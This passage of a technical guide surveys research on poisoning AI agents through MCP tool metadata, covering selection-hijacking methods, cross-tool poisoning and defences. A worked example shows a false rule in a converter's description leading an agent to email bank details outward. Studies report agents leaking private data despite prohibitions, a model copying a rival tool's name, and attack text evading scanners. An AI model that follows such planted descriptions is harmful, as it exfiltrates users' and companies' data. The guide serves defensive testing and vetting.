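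If a host first retrieves a shortlist of tools, a tool's description has to resemble users' requests closely enough to get the tool onto the shortlist, and then get the tool chosen from it. Shi and colleagues wrote a separate part of the description for each stage and tested the parts alone and together on one MetaTool task with GPT-4o. The middle column below follows from the other two.

| Text in the description | Reached the shortlist | Picked, once on the shortlist | Picked overall |
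|---|---|---|---|
| Part for retrieval only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Part for the final choice only | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |

This helps explain why older, handwritten attacks did poorly in the same tests. They told the model to choose the tool but had little to do with the task, so the retriever seldom returned them, and GPT-4o picked the tool at most 32% of the time. If a host shows the model every tool, an attack doesn't have to get past a retriever at all. Retrieval from a large pool offers little protection against tuned text, since a single added tool reached ToolBench's five-tool shortlist for 95% of requests. The researchers tried four retrievers on one task, and the choice of retriever made no difference.

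The attack carries over from the stand-in to the real agent because different systems respond to similar text. Shi and colleagues say that what different retrievers learn about meaning overlaps. BiasBusters found that most models also favour the same tools when making the final choice. When Shi and colleagues tested eight stand-in models against eight targets on one task, the attack's average success rate was above 94% for every stand-in.

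Transfer is less reliable than that figure suggests. A second version of ToolHijacker also used the stand-in model's gradients, which show how small changes to the text would change its output. Descriptions tuned this way on Llama 2 7B worked on Llama 3 70B only 34% of the time. *ToolFlood* (2026) also warns that a mismatch between stand-in and target can lower the success rate. In ToolTweak, the target mattered more than the model that wrote the text. DeepSeek picked the tuned tools about 60% of the time whichever model had tuned them, while Gemini and Llama mostly picked them 20% to 40% of the time (chance is 20%).

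### Selection, harm and task success

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that must all hold for an attack of this kind to cause harm: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code does something malicious. The success rates in ToolTweak and ToolHijacker measure only selection. They don't show how often users would install the tool, so a 96% success rate does not mean that 96% of companies are exposed.

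*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured selection, one kind of harm and task success separately. Its simulated agents worked in ten fields, such as IT operations and portfolio management. Each agent held 11 personal details about an invented user, and its system prompt prohibited disclosing them. The attacker's tool was designed to collect private information through its arguments. The attacker knew the agent's field and tools in targeted runs, but neither in untargeted runs. Each cell gives the targeted result first.

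| Model | Called the attacker's tool | Leakage score (out of 100) | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% / 83.1% | 94.7 / 81.5 | 98.4% / 99.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% / 76.6% | 94.8 / 76.5 | 99.7% / 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5% / 39.0% | 92.6 / 38.5 | 97.1% / 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% / 23.1% | 81.1 / 23.0 | 85.9% / 46.3% |

The 81% to 95% success rates that the paper highlights apply only when the attacker knew the agent's field and tools. Without that knowledge, the attack still worked on Gemma and Llama but failed on GPT-4o mini more than three times out of four. When a model wrote the metadata without any search, targeted success rates were already 72% to 90%. Tuning the metadata with feedback again added fairly little, raising those rates by 4 to 12 points.

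Once an agent called the tool, it nearly always handed over the details, despite the system prompt. The three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks in the targeted runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. For the office assistant, a malicious payment tool could pay Harlow Print on time and keep a copy of the company's bank details. GPT-4o mini's low completion rate in the untargeted runs is harder to interpret, because the main results include no runs without an attack.

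### Results on newer models

The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and ToolHijacker's eight from 2024 or earlier. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026), Dai, Sun and Tao repeated ToolHijacker and the Attractive Metadata Attack on GPT-5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They also tested an advertising-style rewrite from *MPMA* (2025) and their new method, TSA, which searches for descriptions that read naturally and get the tool selected. The agent chose from ten tools: the attacker's, one honest tool for the same job, and eight others. The researchers held back three of every ten requests for the final test. They built their own benchmark, TSABench, from real MCP servers.

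| Method | GPT-5, TSABench | GPT-5, MetaTool | Qwen3.8, TSABench | Qwen3.8, MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising rewrite | 36% | 51% | 25% | 34% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 67% | 64% | 74% | 51% |
| ToolHijacker | 81% | 89% | 72% | 62% |
| TSA | 92% | 90% | 75% | 75% |

A tool with no advantage would get about half the picks against one rival that has an honest description. The Attractive Metadata Attack's 51% on Qwen3.8 therefore shows no clear preference, and the tool with the advertising rewrite was mostly picked less often than its rival. ToolHijacker and TSA got more than half the picks on both models.

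The even split also changes how to read a test with more rivals. On Llama 3.3 70B, the model used for tuning, TSA's success rate fell as Dai and colleagues added honest tools for the same job:

| Honest rivals | TSA's share | Even share | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 50.0% | 38.7 points |
| 2 | 79.1% | 33.3% | 45.8 points |
| 3 | 75.9% | 25.0% | 50.9 points |

The falling success rate looks like growing resistance, but the tool's advantage over an even share rose.

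GPT-5 dates from 2025, and Qwen3.8-27B is a mid-sized model. Tang and colleagues' simulated market used newer models, but it measured whether the agents chose a tool that worked, not how far tuning could shift their choices between equally good tools. A company using one of the strongest current models will have to measure that effect itself.

### Defences in the same studies

Sneh and colleagues had a model paraphrase every description in neutral language before the agent saw it. The table shows their results, averaged over the six models. Without any manipulation, a tool's share of selections was about 20%.

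| Description | Undefended | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed praise | 65.0% | 27.5% |
| Tuned without the defence in place | 55.7% | 39.4% |
| Tuned with the defence in place | – | 48.5% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the effect of the fixed praise but less than half the effect of the tuned text. Tuning against the paraphrased descriptions then restored part of the effect that paraphrasing had removed. A company that tested paraphrasing only against fixed praise would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

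The researchers also considered filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The tuned descriptions were on average slightly more predictable than the originals, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. Combining perplexity with length separated them better because the tuned descriptions were longer, but good documentation is often long too.

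Shi and colleagues tested the ToolHijacker attack on two models trained to ignore instructions hidden in data, StruQ and SecAlign. The models still picked the attacker's tool for 87% to nearly 100% of requests. The researchers attribute this to the attack's text, which describes the task and the tool and contains no obviously foreign command.

Three detectors did little better on the 28 malicious descriptions in the tests. Known-answer detection, which checks whether a model can still follow a simple instruction when the suspect text comes after it, caught none. A perplexity check caught one, and a version that examined short stretches of text caught six. These rates are rough because there were so few descriptions. Dai and colleagues instead prompted a language model to look for malicious descriptions, and it flagged about 80% of those from ToolHijacker but none from the Attractive Metadata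 Attack.

Mo and colleagues tried rewriting the user's request, which barely changed the results and left the tool's metadata intact. A system prompt telling the agent to reject suspicious tools lowered the targeted success rates by at most 7 points. It helped more against attackers who didn't know the agent's field, with reductions of 6 to 22 points. According to the conference abstract of *Attractive Metadata Attack*, the attack also withstood detection by a separate auditor.

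### Promotion or attack

Much of this resembles ordinary marketing. Sneh and colleagues compare their search to the A/B tests that companies run on their web pages, and its effect to search engine optimisation. *MPMA* takes its rewriting styles from advertising. Honest documentation also wins picks, so winning more of them doesn't in itself make a description an attack. Li and colleagues found that fuller descriptions had a clear effect in 21 of 30 comparisons, and in all 21 the tool that explained its arguments or results was picked more often.

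Some definitions come close to that. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists preference manipulation, with added words such as "recommended" and "fastest" as examples. The entry concerns malicious tools, but a scanner that looked only for these words would also flag many harmless ones. Sneh and colleagues object to the tuning itself because it disadvantages other providers of equal merit. This matters to a marketplace, particularly one that pays providers per call, but less to the company running the agent.

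A better test for someone securing an agent is whether the user would still accept the choice after learning what the tool does. A provider fails this test by lying about the tool's function or backers, passing it off as someone else's, hiding what it does with the data, or telling the model to use it whatever the request. During ToolTweak's search, a model that could not raise its tool's share of selections copied a rival tool's name, which is impersonation even though no person asked for it.

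Neither the style of a description nor its success in winning selection shows whether it is honest. In an exploratory test, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to sales text that had offered only empty praise, and the average share of picks fell by only 2 points. When Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to rank descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious), TSA's averaged 4.00 and the honest ones 4.03. A reviewer therefore has to check the claims against what the tool does.

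Honest praise in a tool's description can also hurt users. In Wang's main trials, it drew models towards unsuitable tools. A company can reasonably defend against that effect without accusing the tool's provider of wrongdoing.

### What a tester should build

To test how easily a stranger's tool could take over the company's invoice payments, the tester needs a harmless tool to stand in for the attacker's, at least two honest tools that can do the same job, and some unrelated ones. The payment tools should all have the same schema unless the schema is part of the test, and the tester should rotate their order.

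Tool names can also bias the test. Sneh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B picked a tool whose name ended in "1" over an identical one ending in "2" in 73% of trials, even after they balanced the tools' order. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by adding two random letters to each server's name.

The tester then writes several hundred varied requests, none of which names a tool, and sets most of them aside before any tuning. Variety matters in the tuning set too. The gradient version of ToolHijacker succeeded 32% of the time after tuning on one request and 98% after tuning on seven. To imitate an outsider, the tester should tune on a different model from the one in the host. Invented results for three payment tools might look like this:

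| Description of the test tool | 100 tuning requests | 200 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31% | 30% |
| Fixed praise | 56% | 55% |
| Tuned | 80% | 65% |

On the held-out requests, the tool's share was 30% with the plain description, which is the baseline, and 65% with the tuned one, a gain of 35 points. The 80% share on the requests used in the search is higher partly because the wording was tuned to suit those requests. With 200 held-out requests, the 65% is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

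For every run, the tester should record whether the tool reached the shortlist, whether the model picked it, what data the agent sent to it and whether the user's task succeeded. The tester should separately count runs in which the model picks an unrelated tool or none, because the agent has failed even if the attacker gains nothing. If the host paraphrases or filters descriptions, the tester should repeat the tuning with those defences on.

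## Testing whether one tool's description can redirect the use of others

The tests so far count how often an agent picks a tool. They can miss cross-tool poisoning, in which a harmful description of one tool changes how an agent uses other tools, even if the agent never calls the first one.

### One extra step in a payment

Suppose the currency converter's developer, or someone who has taken over the developer's server, adds a false rule to the description of `convert_currency`. Under this rule, the assistant must send a supplier's bank details to an outside address for verification before any payment. An employee then asks the assistant to pay Harlow Print's March invoice and put the payment date in the calendar. The invoice is in euros, so there is nothing to convert.

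| Step | With the honest description | With the false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_files` | `search_files` |
| 2 | `read_file` | `read_file` |
| 3 | `get_payee` | `get_payee` |
| 4 | `pay_invoice` | `send_email`, with the bank details, to the outside address |
| 5 | `create_event` | `pay_invoice` |
| 6 | – | `create_event` |

The false rule is in the model's input from the first step. After step 3 the model has the bank details and is about to pay, so the rule seems to apply. The model writes a call to `send_email`, and the host runs it with the company's mail credentials. The converter's server never receives a request.

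In the notation for the agent loop, the attacker replaces the descriptions $D$ with a set $\tilde D$ that differs in one tool's text:

$$a_t \sim \pi(m_t, \tilde D)$$

The function $\mathrm{Exec}$, which runs the tools, stays the same, so a review of every tool's code would find nothing wrong. The converter may still convert currencies correctly.

A false precondition also controls the order of calls. In this example, the agent sends the email before making the payment, so the bank details have already been sent even if a manager then refuses the payment. A rule could apply only to invoices above a certain amount, so a test with small invoices would not trigger it. It could also change one argument, such as the payee, without changing the sequence of calls.

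A log of tool calls would show `get_payee`, `send_email` and `pay_invoice`, all from trusted providers and with valid credentials. An investigator would probably suspect the mail tool or the model. To trace the email to the converter, the company needs a record of every tool definition in the model's input at the time, because the converter's server can restore the harmless description afterwards.

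The employee may not notice either, because the false rule adds a step but leaves the rest of the plan intact. Harlow Print still gets paid, and the date still appears in the calendar. A test that checks only whether the agent completed the task would pass this run.

### An experiment with simulated tasks

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested the attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. They used its 97 tasks and 76 tools, with GPT-4o as the model. The attacker's goals were to send money, post messages to a leak channel, book a particular hotel and forward emails.

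The researchers added false preconditions, worded like official instructions, to rarely used, low-risk tools. The preconditions required the use of sensitive tools that agents call often, such as `send_money`. They report that about 40% of the tools were poisoned, though their counts for the four settings add up to 34 of 73, or 47%. Either share is much larger than one bad converter among the office assistant's eight tools. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's action appeared among the agent's planned steps.

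They then tried five existing defences. One was a system prompt telling the model to focus on each tool's core function and ignore possible injected instructions. Another filtered out tools that didn't fit the task, and a third repeated the user's request after every tool call. The other two, Drift and Progent, are security systems that restrict which tool calls an agent can make. Each cell gives the result without the defence, then with it.

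| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 42% / 20% | 44% / 65% | 80% / 76% |
| Tool filter | 42% / 10% | 48% / 56% | 78% / 69% |
| Repeated request | 39% / 43% | 51% / 58% | 76% / 86% |
| Drift | 21% / 25% | 55% / 44% | 76% / 68% |
| Progent | 32% / 20% | 48% / 13% | 73% / 43% |

The tool filter reduced attacks the most, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Progent's 20% attack success rate looks better than it is, because the agent completed only 13% of its tasks under attack and so had fewer chances to do harm. Drift and repeating the request did not reduce attacks. Tool-Guard, the paper's own defence, checks each call before it runs and cut the rate to 2%.

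Differences of a few points in this table mean little. Each defence has its own set of undefended runs, in which the attacks' overall success rate ranges from 21% to 42%. These rates differ partly because the researchers wrote extra attack text to mislead Drift and Progent. In the travel setting, attacks succeeded in none of the tasks in Drift's undefended runs and in all of them in Progent's. In the office setting, which supplies 40 of the 97 tasks, undefended attacks never succeeded more than 8% of the time. An average over the four settings therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

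In Shi and colleagues' detailed results for GPT-4o, task completion without a defence fell by 22 to 36 points under attack. This doesn't support their conclusion that the attack does not significantly reduce the agent's usefulness. But the agent still completed the user's task in some successful attacks. In the undefended bank runs for the system-prompt test, the attack succeeded in 7 of 16 tasks and the agent completed 12 of 16. These add up to 19, so both happened in at least three tasks.

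Other models gave very different results. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 4% of tasks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, 10% on GPT-4o mini, 32% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker doesn't need a popular tool, but the rate on GPT-4o mini rose to 20% when the researchers instead poisoned four of the most frequently used tools and added a poisoned lookalike of the target tool.

### Attacks built on real servers

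*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers. Language models helped write the 1,348 cases, and the researchers checked each one by hand. Their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497, a discrepancy they don't explain. Each case adds one poisoned tool to a server's real tools and gives the agent an ordinary request. The table shows average success rates over 20 model settings.

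| What the poisoned description does | Average success |
|---|---|
| Offers a function the user asks for, but demands a call to another tool first | 36.7% |
| Poses as a background check that must precede the use of other tools | 26.7% |
| Changes an argument in a call that the user did ask for | 46.7% |

The most successful type is also the hardest to spot in a log, because the agent calls the right tool at the right time. At the company, `pay_invoice` would run once, as the employee asked, but the money would go to someone else.

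The highest overall rate was 72.8%, on OpenAI's o1-mini. Models hardly ever refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. In most failed attacks, the model did what the user had asked.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the malicious action. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure, because the attack was no longer stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures. A company would still want to know about them, since a deceptive description had led its agent to call a stranger's tool.

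Malicious text can also reach a model through a tool's output, but it seems to work better in a description. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested 10 open models with identical malicious text in tool descriptions and tool outputs. Nine were more vulnerable to the text in descriptions. On the five models trained specifically to use tools, the attack succeeded 53.3% of the time from a description and 6.7% from an output.

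The researchers also put the same text in the user's message, with the same tools available. On average, the attack succeeded more often from the user's message than from a tool's metadata, by 36 points on the general-purpose models but only 12 on the tool-trained ones. Training a model to use tools may therefore make it more likely to follow tool descriptions. But Qwen3 Next 80B, one of the tool-trained models, had the second-largest gap of all ten models.

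### Whether stronger models are easier to exploit

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better, including an attacker's. Their main evidence comes from Qwen3, an open model available in several sizes, whose reasoning users can turn on or off.

| Qwen3 model | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
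|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every size more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 points. The effect of size is much less clear, since the 14B model was the safest and the 32B model the most vulnerable. Among the other models, the small Phi-4 reached 70.2% and the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.3%.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar overall pattern with real tools. After each run, they checked the agent's workspace for signs that the attack had worked, such as a changed file. Attacks that put instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 66.9% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet, 48.9% on GPT-5 and never on Llama 3.3 70B. A weak model can resist an attack because it can't carry out the extra steps, but that doesn't protect a company that needs an agent capable of paying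 invoices.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

Developers often build a host with a framework, a software library that connects models to tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, presented in November, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether the framework or the model determines how well an agent resists attacks. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 frameworks and, for comparison, directly through OpenAI's programming interface, which they count as a twelfth framework.

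Each run had a legitimate server with five file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder with a planted secret. Another server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received, so the researchers could tell whether data had actually arrived or the agent had only made a call.

The design gives 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 runs. Of these, 237 ended in errors and 268 were skipped, mostly because four frameworks didn't support GPT-5.5. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215 runs, or 22.9%. If every error had been a successful attack, the rate would have been 24.9%.

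| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of the 2,113 successes | Share of the 9,215 scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request arrived, but without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call that the attacker wanted, but nothing arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

Verified loss of the secret occurred in 2.8% of the scored runs, or 2.6% of all 9,720 runs. The overall success rate is about eight times as high.

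Not all of the 1,371 runs in the last row were harmless. In 290 of them, the agent read a planted file that it had no reason to open. In another 1,067, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools were dummies that recorded the call and sent nothing, but a real attacker's tool would have received whatever the agent put in the arguments.

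In those 1,067 runs, the agent called the attacker's tool, so they are not cross-tool poisoning in the strict sense. Excluding them leaves 1,046 successes, or 11.4% of the scored runs. That figure is still not a pure measure of cross-tool poisoning, because in some scenarios the attack came through tool outputs or other routes.

Nine of the twelve frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the twelve checked descriptions for suspicious content, although a simple scanner that the researchers wrote rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. The three exceptions had other causes:

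- **AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed, and no request from it ever reached the attacker's server.
- **Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to load two tools with the same name. This stopped 250 runs before the model was involved. In the other 492 scored runs, the attack succeeded 25.0% of the time, much as it did elsewhere.
- **smolagents (34.4%)** presents tools to the model as Python code, which the researchers think makes attacks easier.

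The rates varied far more among models, from 0.4% on Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% on Amazon Nova Pro. Although the nine frameworks had similar averages, the rates for individual models still varied by framework. For a typical model, the rates in the most and least vulnerable frameworks differed by about 10 points, and for Llama 4 Maverick by 36.5. A company should test the combination of model and framework that it will use.

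### What counts as a successful attack

On GPT-4o mini, malicious instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 61.8% of the time in MCPTox, 10% in the AgentDojo experiment and 2.6% in MCP Security Bench. (The model's average over all 12 kinds of attack in MCP Security Bench was 58.6%.) The three studies counted different things as success: a call the model wrote, an action in the agent's plan, and a change in the workspace. A success rate is therefore of little use for judging an agent unless its definition is given. The definitions explain only part of the gap, because the studies also used different attack texts and tasks.

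Even a clear definition can fail in practice. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited one of their earlier experiments, in which some runs used poisoned tool metadata that told agents to forward data. Their scoring program could label only those runs as attacks, and it could count the use of two tools as a successful attack even when the user had asked for both.

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to find an invoice and email it to the company's accountant. The agent correctly calls `search_files` and `send_email`. A scoring program with this fault would record an ordinary success when the converter's description is honest and an attack when the description is poisoned, even though the agent did the same thing both times.

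The audit covered 180 distinct requests. The original program had given 74 of them one of its three attack labels. After the researchers rescored them without using the poisoning label, four attacks were left:

| What had really happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the user's task as authorised | 58 |
| The agent failed the task but did nothing unauthorised | 1 |
| The output was not valid enough to score | 11 |
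| The agent sent unprotected data to an unauthorised recipient | 1 |
| The agent sent protected data to an unauthorised recipient | 3 |

All four attacks occurred on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only with poisoned metadata. They show that the attack can work, but four cases are too few to estimate how often it does.

Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple check for this fault. Let $B$ be the record of what the agent did and $T$ the condition, clean or poisoned. A scoring rule $f$ should give

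$$f(B, T_{\text{clean}}) = f(B, T_{\text{poisoned}})$$

for every $B$. A tester can take finished runs, swap the condition labels and score them again. If any score changes, the rule is partly measuring the label. Passing the check doesn't prove that the rule is right, because it may still misjudge what the user authorised.

The same experiment was also much smaller than it seemed, because its 10,200 runs came from only 180 distinct requests, based on 15 tasks. The models always gave the same output for the same input, so the repeats added no information about how often attacks succeed. Of the 180 requests, 84 led to invalid output, including all 45 sent to Mistral 7B. Leaving these out can make a small set of results look representative, while counting them as failed attacks makes a model that can't use the tools look secure.

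An attack that misses its final goal can still do damage. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) therefore records separately whether the model refused, the model partly carried out the attack, the agent's controls stopped the model, or the attack reached its goal. When the task needed the malicious tool, a warning label made attacks much less likely to reach their goal, but 76.1% of runs still leaked data locally.

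For the office assistant, a tester should run each request with the honest converter description and again with the poisoned one. For every run, the tester should record whether the poisoned text reached the model, which calls the model wrote, which ones the host ran, what data left the company, and whether the employee's task succeeded. Someone who doesn't know which description the run used should then compare the calls with what the employee had authorised. Developers can run a version of that benchmark, Inspect Evals' *MCPTox*, on their own models. Another model judges success, so testers should check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

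### Whether newer models resist better

Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests in July 2026, and their results include several generations of models from the same companies.

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
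| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |

The newer Claude models resisted much better than the older ones, but Mistral's newer model was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor, so a company can't assume that a newer model will be safer. The newer Claude models are also an exception to the claim that stronger models are easier to exploit, which fitted many models from 2025.

DeepSeek-R1's low rate may be misleading, because the same model had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox. Its success rate was also identical in all nine of the similar frameworks, which would be surprising if it had been using the tools normally. It may rarely have called tools in this set-up, but we can't tell because the researchers didn't measure how often the models completed their tasks without an attack.

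There is direct evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted the attack, since it explicitly refused in 223 runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason. Claude Fable 5's result is a little less certain because the provider's content filter stopped some runs before the model produced any output, and the researchers excluded those runs as errors. A blocked request does no harm, but counting those runs as successful attacks would raise the model's attack success rate to 13.5%.

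The attacks were also fairly easy to anticipate. They came from published techniques, so the models' training may have included similar attacks. The scenarios used a single user request and were the same for every model, and the researchers did not tune the descriptions against each model, as a determined attacker could. The low rates for the newest Claude models show good resistance to known attacks, but not how well they would resist new ones.

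In 4 of the 10 runs in which an attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call the attacker wanted. A host that relied on such warnings in the model's replies would have to check for them before running the call.

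## Deciding which tools and descriptions to admit

A description can't sway an agent that never receives it, so a company can stop many of these attacks by reviewing a tool before installing it. The office assistant's `convert_currency` had no such review. A review would have six steps:

1. Identify the publisher and the server.
2. Read all of the metadata that the model will read.
3. Scan it for suspicious text.
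4. Test the tool beside the tools already installed.
5. Record a fingerprint of the approved text.
6. If the text changes, block the tool until someone approves the new version.

The company can't count on its software to check tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that does. They sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The developers of LangChain replied that their library should pass on exactly what a server provides and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service. These answers are reasonable only if someone vets the server, which leaves the job to whoever runs the host.

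### Who published the tool

A tool's name is weak evidence of who made it. The Model Context Protocol calls for unique tool names only within a server. Several servers may also share a name, so the specification advises clients not to rely on it to tell them apart. This allows tool squatting, in which an attacker publishes a tool under a name or identity that people or agents will mistake for someone else's. For example, an attacker could offer a `pay_invoice` tool on a server that has a payment firm's name.

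Most shared tool names are probably innocent, because many developers choose generic names such as `read_file`. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,831 published MCP servers in *From Docs to Descriptions* and counted 7,894 cases of repeated tool names. A company that refused every duplicate would refuse a large part of what is available.

The reviewer should instead record details that are harder to copy, such as the server's web address or the exact package and version, and confirm them on the payment firm's own website. The host can then add its own prefix to each tool's name, as in `payfirm.pay_invoice`. MCP recommends such a prefix where names clash. The prefix also avoids a problem Shaikh and Montaruli ran into when building their tests, which is that some frameworks' adapters fail or drop one of the definitions when two tools have the same name.

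For the converter, the review could end here. Nobody at the company knows who maintains it, and other currency converters exist.

### Reading what the model reads

An MCP tool definition can also contain icons, an output schema and a title for display. An approval screen that shows only titles hides the descriptions, which are the text that most affects the model's behavior. MCP recommends that applications make clear to users which tools are available to the model, but this doesn't require them to show the descriptions.

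The reviewer should work from the server's raw reply to `tools/list`, fetched with the agent's own credentials, since the list may depend on them. They should also make invisible characters visible and translate any foreign-language text. A currency converter needs an amount and two currencies, so if its metadata mentions suppliers, bank details or email, the reviewer should ask the developer why.

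MCP requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but the specification's page about tools has no equivalent rule for descriptions. It defines a description only as a "human-readable description of functionality". It advises clients to validate a tool's results before passing them to the model, but gives no such advice about the tool's definition.

Annotations can do harm if a host relies on them. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers suggested that a client might approve a tool automatically when a trusted server marks it as read-only, and ask the user to confirm when the server marks it as destructive. If the host also accepted an unknown developer's labels, that developer could avoid the confirmation by marking a destructive tool as read-only. It is safer for the company to assign these labels itself.

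Even a careful reader can't tell from the text whether it matches the code. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the descriptions in their survey with the tools' source code. These are some of the defects it found:

| Defect | Cases | As a share of the 10,831 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a parameter the wrong meaning | 3,449 | 32% |
| Doesn't describe what the tool returns | 3,093 | 29% |
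| Omits something the code does | 931 | 9% |
| Omits side effects | 773 | 7% |
| Describes something the code doesn't do | 572 | 5% |

The counts depend heavily on the method. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a Cisco scanner, which compares tools with their descriptions, on 100 servers with 754 tools. It reported only two problems, both false alarms. The most likely reason for the gap is that the survey counted any inaccuracy, while a security scanner looks for dangerous ones.

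Wang and colleagues blame a habit of writing the code first and the description last. A description that omits a side effect is therefore a reason to question the developer, but it isn't evidence of an attack. The omission still matters to the company, because an agent can do damage without any attacker if the description doesn't mention, for example, that the tool deletes the original file.

### What a scanner catches

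Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner checks tool descriptions for encoded text, length over 500 characters, and instruction patterns, such as an imperative verb followed by a tool name or a web address. They ran it on their 45 attack scenarios, which contain 95 descriptions, and on 125 honest descriptions from ten public servers. The scanner rejected a whole scenario if it flagged even one description.

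| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Honest descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| Length | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The first check made every detection, and the other two added nothing but three false alarms. The check for encoded text missed its targets because it looked only for Base64 and hexadecimal, while the attacks used ROT13, a simple letter substitution.

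Six of the nine false alarms came from legitimate references to another tool on the same server, such as "Use read_text_file instead". The sentence "Call get_payee first" in the office assistant's `pay_invoice` description would probably trigger the same check. The check is still necessary because a false precondition in an attack is phrased the same way.

Some of the 25 missed scenarios put the malicious text outside the description, for example in a tool's output. Others phrased it as a policy, wrote it in another language or hid it in invisible characters. Attacks with hidden Unicode characters never succeeded in 209 scored runs, but instructions in Chinese or German, presented as a compliance requirement, succeeded 66% of the time, almost three times the average for all attacks. Translating descriptions before scanning them would be an easy improvement, though nobody in the study measured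 how much it helps.

A fluent description that reads like ordinary documentation can get past both scanners and human readers.

Suppose a registry applies this scanner to 1,000 honest tools and 5 hostile ones, and suppose the measured rates hold there. The expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72 | 928 | 1,000 |
| Hostile | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5 |

The chance that a flagged tool is hostile is then

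$$\Pr(\text{hostile}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{5\times 0.444}{5\times 0.444 + 1000\times 0.072} \approx \frac{2.2}{74.2} \approx 3\%$$

The registry's staff would have to review about 74 tools to find two hostile ones, and would probably admit the other three hostile ones. A clean scan lowers the chance that a tool is hostile only slightly, from 0.50% to 0.30%.

These figures are rough. Nine false alarms in 125 descriptions could reflect a true rate of about 4% to 13%, or 40 to 130 false alarms per 1,000 tools. The 44.4% is a rate per scenario, and real attackers may favour the kinds of attack that the scanner misses. For a small company, missed attacks matter more than false alarms, because its eight tools would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

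A scanner that looked for subtler wording would raise many more alarms. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, found risky cues in 24.5% of 420 public tool descriptions. The cues include phrases like "include relevant context", which also appear in the researchers' own attacks. Flagging every such description would raise about 245 alarms per 1,000 tools.

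### Testing the tool beside the others

The cross-tool tests described earlier apply when deciding whether to admit a new tool. The tester runs the same requests with and without the new tool and looks for changes in how the agent uses the old ones. The test should cover both what the tools can do together and what the model reads in their descriptions.

Zha and colleagues give the example of a server with two tools. `execute_command` runs commands, but it checks their text and refuses dangerous ones, such as a command to delete files. `write_file` saves text to a file. An attacker can use `write_file` to save the forbidden command in a script and then have `execute_command` run the script. The check allows this because the text of the second call contains nothing forbidden. Someone reviewing `write_file` alone would see an ordinary tool for saving files.

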